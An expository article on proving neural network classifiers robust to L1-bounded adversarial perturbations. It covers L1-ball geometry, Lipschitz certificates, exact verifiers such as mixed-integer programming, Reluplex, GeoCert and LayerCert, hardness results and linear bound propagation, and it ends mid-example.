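# Certifying neural network robustness against L1-ball perturbations: methods and their limits

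## What an L1 certificate says, and the shape of the L1 ball

A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a classifier switch to a wrong answer. Robustness certification proves that, for a particular network and input, no perturbation below a stated size changes the predicted class.

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in several ways. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers in the input. An L1 certificate is a proof that the classifier's output stays the same for every perturbation whose L1 norm is at most a fixed limit.

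Researchers first studied adversarial manipulation in email filtering, where a spammer alters a message until the filter lets it through (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017, *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*). According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Biggio and colleagues later showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. The paper adds that many of the defences proposed over the next decade looked effective until someone wrote a better attack. A certificate rules out any successful attack on the input and within the budget it covers, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

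### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, d is 784 and there are ten classes. Each pixel value lies between 0 for black and 1 for white, so every valid image is in the box [0,1]^d, called the pixel range.

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive wherever the classifier has a clear favourite and falls to zero on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. A perturbation δ adds δ₁ to the first number, δ₂ to the second and so on, and three norms measure how large it is:

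- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … , the total change.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the ordinary straight-line length.
- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of the |δᵢ|, whatever the other coordinates do.

Hein and Andriushchenko write the attacker's task as a minimisation problem. The attacker seeks the δ with the smallest norm such that x + δ is a valid input and some other class scores at least as high there as the original one. That smallest norm is the classifier's robust radius at x. Under L∞ the smallest change alters every coordinate slightly, while under L1 it tends to be sparse, in the extreme case changing only one coordinate. For a neural network the problem is non-convex, and in general nobody can solve it efficiently, so researchers bound the robust radius from above and below.

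### Attacks bound the radius from above, certificates from below

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction. If it finds one with L1 norm 0.8, the robust radius is at most 0.8. If it finds none, that proves nothing, because a better search might still succeed. A certificate proves that every input in the L1 ball of some radius ε around x gets the same class. The ball contains every input whose absolute coordinate changes from x sum to at most ε. The robust radius is then at least ε. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) calls this property local robustness. It is "local" because it concerns only one input and its surroundings.

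A certification method is sound if it certifies only robust inputs, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust input. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, so sound methods are judged by how much they can certify. Completeness is harder. Mangal and colleagues cite the result of Katz and colleagues that complete certification of neural networks is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known complete algorithm can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. When an incomplete method fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable, or the method may be too weak to prove it robust.

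A method's certified radius at an input is the largest radius for which the method proves that the prediction stays constant around that input. Some methods compute it directly. Others can only test a radius chosen in advance, so finding the certified radius takes a binary search. For example, if the proof fails at 1, the search tries 0.5, and if that succeeds, it tries 0.75. The certified radius depends on both the network and the method, so a sharper method can raise it for the same network.

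Researchers measure a network's robustness over a test set by its certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at ε or more. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. At an L1 radius of 1, an attack fools it on 250 of those 900, and a sound method certifies 550. Its accuracy against the worst possible L1 perturbation at that radius is then between 55% and 65%. The remaining 100 images are unresolved until someone improves the attack or the proof.

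Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a network's confidently wrong prediction can still have a valid certificate. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but computing it requires labels, which a deployed network does not have. They also note that robustness and certifiability are independent. A heavily trained network may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it, while the robust radius of a linear classifier has an exact formula but may be tiny.

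### What a budget of 1 covers

With an L1 budget of 1 on pixels in [0,1], an attacker can turn one value from black to white, move 100 values by 0.01 each, or move one value by 0.5 and fifty others by 0.01 each. The absolute changes sum to 1 in each case. A certificate of L1 radius 1 covers all three attacks and every other way of dividing the budget.

The other norms measure the same changes very differently, so equal radii in different norms give different guarantees. The black-to-white flip has L2 norm 1 and L∞ norm 1, while the 100 small changes have L2 norm 0.1 and L∞ norm 0.01. An L∞ certificate of radius 0.01 therefore covers the small changes but not the flip. It also covers a shift of all 784 values by 0.01, which has L1 norm 7.84.

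Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* that standard image files store each value in steps of 1/255, so an adversarial image must use those steps to be a valid image file. An L1 radius of 1 therefore allows at most 255 single steps, which can change at most 255 values. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so turning one pixel from black to white changes the image by 3 in L1 distance, which is outside a radius of 1.

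### Corners, faces and volume

The L1 ball is a square standing on one corner in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. In *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, Keith Ball (1997) describes the general shape in d dimensions, the cross-polytope, as the convex hull of 2d points. These points are the ball's corners, and they lie at distance ε from the center in the positive and negative direction along each axis. A perturbation at a corner changes a single coordinate by the full ε, and every other point of the ball is a weighted average of corners.

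The L1 ball has 2^d flat faces, far more than its 2d corners. Each face consists of the perturbations whose absolute values sum to the full radius and whose coordinates follow one pattern of plus and minus signs, and there are 2^d such patterns. The L∞ ball is a cube, and its numbers are reversed. It has 2d faces and 2^d corners, one for each way of pushing every coordinate to its limit. For the 784-pixel digit image, the L1 ball has 1,568 corners and the cube has about 10^236, so a computer can quickly list every corner of the L1 ball but could never do the same for the cube.

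The volume follows from a short induction that Ball gives for ε = 1. The sign patterns cut the ball into 2^d identical pieces. The piece in which all coordinates are positive or zero is a cone of height ε, and its base is the same kind of piece in one dimension fewer. A cone in d dimensions has volume height × base / d. Each added dimension therefore multiplies the volume by ε and divides it by d, which gives ε^d/d! for the piece and

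volume of the L1 ball = (2ε)^d / d!

The cube with the same ε has volume (2ε)^d, so the L1 ball fills half of it in two dimensions, a sixth in three, and less than one three-millionth in ten.

The L1 ball is also very uneven. Its corners lie at straight-line distance ε from the centre, while the middle of each face is only ε/√d away. For the digit image, the corners are therefore 28 times as far from the centre. Ball observes that most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies towards its corners, whereas most of the L1 ball's volume lies away from them. A point drawn uniformly from the L1 ball around a digit image changes a typical pixel by roughly ε/784 and almost never comes near a corner.

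Testing a classifier with random noise is therefore not enough to establish L1 robustness. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) compared the smallest L1 perturbation that changes a linear classifier's answer with the amount of noise, drawn uniformly from an L1 ball, needed to change it in a fixed share of draws. When the classifier's weights point in a random direction, the noise has to be larger by a factor that grows like √(2d ln d), up to constants that depend on the share. At d = 784 that expression is about 100, so a classifier can pass any realistic number of random trials at a given radius and still fail at a corner of an L1 ball with a radius about a hundred times smaller.

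### How far a linear function can move on the ball

The basic calculation in L1 certification finds how much a linear function can change when its input changes by a vector δ whose L1 norm is at most ε. A linear function multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it changes by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … .

Each term is at most |wᵢ|·|δᵢ| in absolute value, and no |wᵢ| exceeds the largest of them. Replacing every weight by the largest gives

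|w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …| ≤ max|wᵢ| · (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + …) ≤ ε · max|wᵢ|

An attacker can reach this bound by putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, which moves the input to a corner of the L1 ball. If any of the budget goes to a coordinate with a smaller absolute weight, the attack falls short of the bound.

Every norm on perturbations has a dual norm on weights, which is the largest value that a linear function with those weights takes on the unit ball. The dual of L1 is L∞, the largest absolute weight, written ‖w‖∞. The dual of L2 is L2 itself, because an attacker limited to an L2 distance of ε does best by moving in the direction of w, which increases the function by ε·‖w‖₂. The dual of L∞ is L1, because the attacker can move every coordinate by ε in the helpful direction, which increases the function by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

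The distance to a linear decision boundary follows at once. Suppose the margin between two classes is a linear function with weights w. To reach the boundary, a perturbation has to lower the margin to zero. A budget of ε lowers it by at most ε times the dual norm of w, so the smallest sufficient budget is

- margin / ‖w‖∞ for L1,
- margin / ‖w‖₂ for L2,
- margin / ‖w‖₁ for L∞.

Franceschi and colleagues prove the same formulas geometrically, by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary. The L1 ball first touches at a corner, unless several weights tie for the largest. It then touches along an edge or face, and the attacker can split the budget among the tied coordinates without weakening the attack.

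Suppose a classifier has three input features and its margin is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 6x₃ + 0.1. At x = (0.4, 0.5, 0.8), the margin is 4.2.

| Norm | Dual norm of the weights | Distance to the boundary | A shortest change that gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest absolute weight: 6 | 0.70 | (0, 0, −0.70) |
| L2 | straight-line length: 7 | 0.60 | (−0.17, +0.26, −0.51) |
| L∞ | sum of absolute weights: 11 | 0.38 | (−0.38, +0.38, −0.38) |

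The L1 attacker leaves two inputs alone and lowers the third from 0.8 to 0.1. The L2 attacker's change has an L1 norm of 0.94 and the L∞ attacker's has one of 1.15, so both would exceed the L1 budget. If the second input had been 0.2 instead of 0.5, the margin would have been 5.1 and the L1 distance 0.85. The shortest L1 change would then have lowered the third input from 0.8 to −0.05, which is outside the pixel range, as corners of the L1 ball can be.

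The pattern in the last column has a closed form, which *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits to Melachrinoudis. For a general p-norm, which sums the p-th powers of the absolute changes and takes the p-th root, the shortest change moves coordinate i in proportion to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight. At p = ∞ the exponent is 0, so all coordinates with nonzero weight move equally. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change concentrates on the coordinate with the largest weight, until only that coordinate moves.

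With more than two classes, the predicted class has a separate boundary with each other class. Hein and Andriushchenko take the difference between the predicted class's weights and those of each other class, compute the distance to each boundary, and keep the smallest. The class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. If a class's score is 4.2 lower than the predicted class's and the largest weight difference is 6, its boundary is 0.7 away in L1. If another class's score is 5 lower and the largest weight difference is 10, its boundary is only 0.5 away.

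A linear function reaches its extremes over the L1 ball at the corners, so checking all 2d of them is enough to certify it. Even a network with one nonlinear unit can have a positive margin at every corner and a negative margin elsewhere in the ball. Suppose the margin after a perturbation of two inputs is 0.4 − δ₂ + max(0, δ₂ − δ₁), where max(0, ·) is the ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit in such networks. With a budget of 1, the margin at the four corners is 0.4, 0.4, 1.4 and 1.4. Halfway along a face, at δ = (0.5, 0.5), it is −0.1, and the prediction has changed.

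### The Lipschitz certificate

One way to carry the linear argument over to networks is to ask only how fast the scores can change. A function f is c-Lipschitz in L1, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, if for every pair of inputs

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c · ‖x − x′‖₁

For a linear function, c is the largest absolute weight. Hein and Andriushchenko's general formula implies that for a smooth function, c is the largest absolute partial derivative at any input, which is the fastest rate at which the score can change when only one coordinate moves. This is again the dual norm, applied to the gradient instead of fixed weights.

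Suppose every class score is c-Lipschitz and a perturbation has L1 norm ε. The score of the predicted class falls by at most cε. The score of any rival rises by at most cε. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2cε, and the prediction cannot change as long as this is less than the margin:

certified L1 radius = margin / (2c)

Levine and Feizi state the rule in this form. Once c is known, applying it requires one evaluation of the network to find the margin, then one division.

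The rule is sound, but the radius it certifies can be much smaller than the true distance. In the three-input example above, the two class scores could have weights (4, 0, 5) and (2, 3, −1). Their difference is still (2, −3, 6), so the true L1 distance is still 0.7. The largest absolute weight in either score is 5, so the rule certifies only 4.2 / (2 × 5) = 0.42. Part of the gap arises because the rule assumes that both scores change at the rate of the steeper one. The rest arises because it treats the scores separately, as though changing one coordinate could do the most possible harm to both.

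Brau and colleagues and *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) give the L1 radius as margin / L, without the 2. Here L bounds the sum of the changes in all the scores, whereas c bounds the change in each score. The fall of the winner plus the rise of a rival can never exceed that sum, so the 2 is unnecessary. In the example, L is 6, the largest total that any one input contributes across the two scores, and the certified radius is exactly 0.7. With 1,000 classes, though, L can be up to 1,000 times c, and then margin / (2c) is a much better bound. Anyone who compares published radii has to check which constant is in the denominator. For either version, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the guarantee is tight if the Lipschitz constant is all one knows about the network, so certifying a larger radius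 takes more information.

Hein and Andriushchenko bound the gradient of the difference between two class scores directly, and only inside a ball of radius R around the input. The certified radius is the margin divided by this local bound, or R if R is smaller, since the bound holds only inside the ball. They choose the R that gives the largest certified radius. For linear classifiers, the certified radius is exact. They use a local bound because an ideal robust classifier is almost flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and a global Lipschitz constant has to account for the sharpest transition anywhere, however far it is from the input. In their experiments, which used the L2 norm and small networks, the local Lipschitz bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

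All of this requires a trustworthy c, which is hard to get for a network trained without certification in mind. Sampling cannot guarantee one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates the local Lipschitz constant by applying extreme value statistics to sampled gradients. The estimate can fall below the true maximum, which makes the radius too large, so CLEVER is a useful measurement but not a certificate.

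The simplest sound value of c is the product of the layers' factors, where a layer's factor bounds how much it can stretch distances. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. These factors are easy to compute in L1. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix, the factor is the largest sum of absolute weights leaving any one input. This follows from the corner argument, since the output changes most when the whole perturbation goes to the input with the greatest total effect. A ReLU doesn't increase distances, so its factor is 1. For a final score, the factor is the largest absolute weight.

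The product is always a valid c, but Brau and colleagues call the resulting estimate "overly pessimistic". For example, suppose two hidden units both compute max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the score is the first minus the second. The score is always zero, so the true c is zero. But each input feeds two units with weight 1, so the hidden layer's factor is 2. The last layer's factor is 1, so the product is 2. Multiplying the factors assumes that every layer reaches its worst case on the same input, with no cancellation between units and no inactive ReLUs. The error compounds across layers, so if each of ten factors is twice as large as it should be, the certified radius is 1,024 times too small. Brau and colleagues report that attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite bound on their response to an input change over the whole input space, so the product gives no usable c for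 networks that contain them.

Much of the later work therefore changes the network instead of the estimate. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) combined a bound of this kind that takes little compute with a training procedure that enlarges the certified regions, and obtained non-trivial guarantees even for large networks. Brau and colleagues survey a decade of layers designed to have a factor of 1, which keeps the product at 1 at any depth. Most of those designs control the L2 factor. For L1, smoothing provides a known c by averaging a network's outputs over noisy copies of the input. The noise determines c, regardless of the network's weights.

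## Exact verification over an L1 ball

An exact verifier finds the lowest margin in the L1 ball, or the L1 distance to the nearest input where the prediction changes. For most networks, checking the ball's 2d corners is not enough, so exact methods rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear.

### When the corners are enough

Suppose two inputs both start at 0, the budget is 1, and the margin is 0.4 − max(0, min(x₁, x₂)). The margin is 0.4 at the centre. Changing only one input keeps the smaller of the two at or below 0, so the margin stays at 0.4 along both axes, including at the corners of the ball. At (0.5, 0.5), however, the margin is −0.1. A ReLU network can compute this function, because min(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

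The inputs that change the prediction form a small triangle, covering 1% of the ball, in which both coordinates exceed 0.4. Its nearest point to the centre is (0.4, 0.4), so the robust radius is 0.8. Over three quarters of the ball the margin is flat, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow there.

Checking the corners is enough when the margin is concave, meaning that its value at a weighted average of inputs is at least the same weighted average of its values at those inputs. Every point of the L1 ball is a weighted average of corners, so the margin there is at least the lowest corner value. Linear margins are concave. The margin of a multiclass linear classifier is also concave because it is the smallest of several linear functions. The same is true of any linear function minus positive multiples of ReLUs that act directly on the input.

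A weaker condition is also enough, namely that the set of inputs with a positive margin is convex. The example violates this condition because the margin is positive at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not at (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the segment between them. Ordinary training does not enforce either condition.

### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program minimises a function under constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) formulated robustness verification as such a program in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Commercial solvers already existed, so the task was to describe the ball and the network with as few whole-number variables as possible.

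Absolute values are not linear, but an L1 ball still has a short linear description. Write the change to each coordinate as the difference of two non-negative numbers:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0, vᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ(uᵢ + vᵢ) ≤ ε

If a pixel rises by 0.3, u can be 0.3 and v 0. The solver could also set them to 0.5 and 0.2, but then the same rise would count as 0.7 against the budget. The constraints therefore allow every change in the L1 ball and no others. For a 784-pixel image, 1,568 variables and one budget inequality replace the 2^784 inequalities that describe the ball's faces. Keeping pixels in range adds only the constraints 0 ≤ xᵢ′ ≤ 1. Tjeng and colleagues use an equivalent form with one auxiliary variable per coordinate.

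An L2 ball needs the quadratic constraint Σ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)² ≤ ε², so the solver has to handle mixed-integer quadratic programs. An L∞ ball needs only a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. None of the L1, L2 and L∞ norms adds an integer variable.

Those variables come from the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU receives z, returns y, and z lies between l and h for every input in the ball. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and y = z. If h is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the program gives it a binary variable a:

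y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a = 0 or 1

Setting the binary variable a to 0 forces the ReLU unit's output y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal the unit's input z. In the first layer, the lower and upper limits on z, l and h, follow from the dual norm, because moving from the center of an L1 ball of radius ε to any other point in it changes z by at most ε times the unit's largest absolute weight. Limits for deeper layers take more work to compute, but tighter limits leave fewer units that could be either active or inactive within the ball.

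The solver can then minimise the margin against each rival class. It can also minimise Σ(uᵢ + vᵢ) subject to a rival scoring at least as high as the original class, which gives the robust radius directly.

In the two-input example, both ReLUs are undecided, so there are four settings. With the outer ReLU off, the margin is 0.4. With it on, the margin is 0.4 minus the smaller input, and under either setting of the inner ReLU a linear program finds the minimum of −0.1 at (0.5, 0.5). With k undecided units there are 2^k settings, but a solver rarely has to check them all. It first solves a linear relaxation, which lets the binary variables take fractional values. The relaxation's minimum is never above the true minimum, so if it is positive, the solver can discard every setting the relaxation covers.

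Running time therefore depends mostly on how many ReLUs stay undecided. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on MNIST handwritten digits with an L∞ radius of 0.1. One network had 4,804 ReLUs and was trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case error. On average, only 121 of its ReLUs were undecided, and finding a proof or a counterexample took 3.5 seconds. Over 95% of the images required no branching. A network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples instead, had 546 undecided ReLUs, and verification took 136 seconds.

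The largest network they verified had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. But the network misclassified 73% of unperturbed test images, so the result demonstrates scale more than useful robustness. These results are for L∞ balls, and an L1 ball can leave a very different set of units undecided.

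### Minimal L1 distances found with Reluplex

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured exact L1 distances in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* using Reluplex, a sound and complete verifier that extends the simplex method for linear programming to ReLUs. Reluplex determines whether any input within a given distance receives a chosen wrong label, and a binary search then narrows the minimal distance to within 0.001. The search starts from an adversarial example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for a small change that causes misclassification.

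Their version of Reluplex supported only the L∞ norm, so they encoded L1 distance with ReLUs, using the identity |x| = max(0, 2x) − x. This adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. The u − v encoding avoids these extra ReLUs because limiting the total change requires only an upper bound on the absolute value of each change.

The experiment used ten MNIST images and tried to push each towards all nine other digits, which gave 90 searches per network and norm. The two networks had the same design, but one was trained normally and the other on adversarial examples with L∞-bounded perturbations. The distances below are averages over the searches that finished.

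| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's distance | Proven minimum | Average improvement per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| Standard, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the six L1 searches on the standard network as too few and concluded from the other 64 that the attack comes within about 6% of the L1 optimum on average. In both L1 rows, the average of the per-search percentages is much higher than the percentage calculated from the two mean distances, so the attack probably did worst where the minimal distance was short. Across the experiments, they found many cases in which the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result because gradient descent had settled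 in a local minimum.

The finished searches are also a biased sample. The attack's mean L1 distance was 7.55 over all 90 searches on the standard network but 1.94 over the six that finished, so Reluplex completed mainly the easy cases, where the attack had found a nearby adversarial example. For the same reason, the rise from 1.73 to 6.36 does not measure how much adversarial training helped against L1 changes. In L∞, 35 searches finished on both networks, and their mean minimal distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, but no such comparison was possible for L1. Each distance is also for one chosen wrong label, whereas the robust radius is the smallest distance across all nine wrong labels.

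### GeoCert: searching outwards region by region

A binary search over a yes-or-no verifier yields little until one of its queries finishes. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) proposes GeoCert, which explores the input space outwards from x and has a valid certificate throughout.

GeoCert searches through the network's linear regions. For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear function. The inputs that produce this pattern form a convex region with flat faces, and crossing a face normally switches one ReLU. Jordan and colleagues prove that the regions fit together face to face, so each face belongs to at most two of them.

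1. Find the region that contains x. Compute the L1 distance from x to each of its faces, including any piece of the decision boundary inside the region, and put the faces in a queue with the nearest first.
2. Take the nearest face from the queue.
3. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the robust radius.
4. Otherwise open the region on the other side, unless it is already open, add its faces to the queue and go back to step 2.

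The stopping rule is correct because faces leave the queue in order of distance. A straight line from x to any point in an unopened region crosses a face already in the queue, and the crossing is no farther from x than the point is. So when a boundary face reaches the front, no undiscovered boundary is nearer. For the same reason, if the user stops the search early, the distance of the last face taken from the queue is still a certified radius.

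The two-input margin from above illustrates the sequence. Let the input be (0.35, 0.2), where the margin is 0.2, and let the coordinates take any real values. The nearest face is the line x₁ = x₂, at L1 distance 0.15. GeoCert crosses it and opens the region beyond. The next face is x₂ = 0, at distance 0.20, and the margin is constant beyond it. The third face is the decision boundary, which begins at (0.4, 0.4), at distance 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The search stops there, having certified radii of 0.15, 0.20 and finally 0.25, which is the exact radius. It never opens the region where x₁ is negative and smaller than x₂, which is 0.35 away.

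Under the L1 norm, computing the distance to a face requires solving a linear program. GeoCert can skip many of these programs by first computing the distance to the plane containing the face, which has a dual-norm formula and never exceeds the distance to the face. If the plane is farther away than a known adversarial example, GeoCert can discard the face. GeoCert can also add a Lipschitz term to each distance, which is the margin at a point divided by an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant. The search then starts from the Lipschitz certificate instead of zero and opens fewer regions where the margin is large.

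GeoCert's algorithm and proof cover L1, but its published run times are for L2 and L∞. Jordan and colleagues ran it on 128 MNIST images of ones and sevens, using two networks with 70 and 40 hidden units. Computing exact L2 distances took an average of 4.8 and 21.9 seconds respectively, compared with 4.0 and 5.8 for mixed-integer programming. For L∞, GeoCert took 1.3 and 4.0 seconds, compared with 0.9 and 0.7. On a network with 60 hidden units, neither method could finish within a five-minute limit, and GeoCert certified larger radii in every case. That comparison favours GeoCert because the mixed-integer solver tested only radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not report a value such as 1.6.

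### What a hierarchical search saves

GeoCert treats all faces alike, although they come from different layers. The first layer's ReLUs cut the input space along hyperplanes, and each later layer cuts the resulting pieces further, producing a hierarchy of nested regions. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces LayerCert, which searches this hierarchy from the top.

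LayerCert starts with coarse regions, which depend only on the first layer's pattern. When a coarse region becomes the nearest unexplored one, LayerCert finds the subregion closest to x and searches its neighbours inside the same parent. This saves work in three ways. LayerCert computes one distance per region, whereas GeoCert may compute one for every face through which it could enter the region. The programs near the top of the hierarchy are smaller because they contain only the early layers' constraints. LayerCert also never compares fine subregions from different parents. Lim and colleagues prove that, barring exact ties in distance, each program LayerCert solves can be matched to a distinct program that GeoCert solves, which has at least the same constraints.

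The hierarchy also allows pruning. If a fast incomplete method proves that a coarse region contains no decision boundary within the radius of interest, LayerCert discards that region and all its subregions. GeoCert would have to process those subregions one at a time.

Lim and colleagues compared the methods on 12 networks with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units, using 100 MNIST images of ones and sevens and a limit of 30 minutes per image. A LayerCert variant with pruning or a similar shortcut was always the fastest. On a network with three layers of 50 units, every method timed out on at least one image. The theory covers every p-norm with p ≥ 1, but the experiments measured L∞ and L2 distances. Lim and colleagues did not compare LayerCert with mixed-integer solvers.

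These sizes and times date from 2017 to 2020. The practical verification methods listed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) include two from 2022, cutting planes and bounds that treat several neurons together. The older figures are therefore a poor guide to the largest network an exact solver can handle in 2026.

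### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Faster solvers can't avoid long running times in the worst case unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that deciding whether an L∞ adversarial example exists for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, and extends the result to other p-norms. The defender's problem, verifying that none exists, is coNP-complete. An attacker who succeeds can show the altered input, and anyone can check it with one run of the network. Robustness has no comparably short proof in general unless NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt.

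*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard. A box is an L∞ ball or a stretched version of one, so this theorem alone does not show that the problem is NP-hard over an L1 ball.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that even approximating the minimal L1 distance is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it for every ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. The proof translates set-cover problems, which ask for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list, into networks. A good estimate of a network's L1 distance would then give a good estimate of the size of the smallest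 cover, and finding such an estimate is known to be hard. The theorem concerns the worst network of each size, so an efficient method may still come much closer on a particular trained network.

Computing the constant for a Lipschitz certificate does not avoid this difficulty. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the L1 or L∞ constant to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. The hypothesis is that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, has no algorithm much faster than exponential.

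A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. Listing them all takes polynomial time for a fixed d, but the power of n grows with d. Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no exact verification algorithm can confine the exponential part of its running time to d alone, as in 2^d·n³, even for networks with one hidden layer. They also prove that listing the regions is essentially optimal under the exponential time hypothesis.

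Their theorem is about deciding whether the output is positive anywhere in the input space, not inside an L1 ball. For one hidden layer, hardness also holds for L1 balls centered at the origin. Froese and colleagues also prove hardness for a geometric containment problem that is equivalent to deciding whether a one-hidden-layer network without constant terms has a positive output anywhere. Halving the input of such a network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and therefore inside every L1 ball around it.

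They also find a case in which L1 is easier than L∞. For input-convex networks, whose output is by design a convex function of the input, the L1 Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time. For L∞ they give an algorithm whose exponential part depends only on d. The difference comes from the shapes of the two balls. A convex function's slope never decreases along a fixed direction, so its greatest L1 slope appears far out along one of the 2d axis directions, which are the corners of the L1 ball, while the L∞ ball has 2^d corners to check.

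## Passing linear bounds through the network

An exact verifier may have to check both the on and off states of every ReLU that can switch within the L1 ball. Linear bound propagation avoids this by enclosing each such ReLU between two straight lines. These lines combine into a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin on the ball, and the dual norm gives that function's lowest value there. If this value is positive, the prediction cannot change. The method is sound and runs in polynomial time, but it is incomplete because the linear function can fall below zero where the margin does not.

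### The algorithm, and where the norm enters

Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, write out the calculation for any p-norm. For the L1 ball of radius ε around an input x, the steps are:

1. Bound the input of each first-layer ReLU. If the unit computes w·x + b, then no change within the ball can move this value by more than ε·max|wᵢ|. That gives a lower limit l and an upper limit h. (The norm enters here.)
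2. Relax each undecided ReLU. The others are already linear on the ball. For an input z, the output is at most h(z − l)/(h − l), the line that meets the ReLU at both ends of its range, and at least αz for any slope α from 0 to 1.
3. Substitute backwards. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its lower line and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result is linear in the outputs of the layer before, so the same replacement works there, and so on back to the input.
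4. Find the lowest value on the ball. The margin now has a linear lower bound with one coefficient per input coordinate. Evaluate it at x and subtract ε times the largest absolute coefficient. (The norm enters here.)

Step 2 requires l and h for the units in every layer, so a verifier works through the network one layer at a time. It applies steps 3 and 4 to each second-layer unit, relaxes that layer, and then does the same for the third layer and so on. Finally, it bounds the margin against each rival class. If any of these bounds is zero or negative, the outcome is "unknown".

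To certify an L2 or L∞ ball, the verifier replaces the largest absolute coefficient in steps 1 and 4 with the corresponding dual norm. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, describe this as the only change that their version of the calculation needs for another norm. The change still affects every layer, because step 4 gives the limits of each deeper unit, and those limits determine the lines in step 2.

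A certificate depends only on the sign of the final bound. Song and colleagues, who do the calculation in fixed-point arithmetic, warn that the backward substitution amplifies numerical errors, which can flip that sign when the bound is close to zero. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), designed their verifier DeepZ to stay sound under floating-point rounding.

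### An L1 ball that the method certifies and an L∞ ball that it does not

Suppose two inputs start at 0 and can take any real value, the radius is 1, and the margin is

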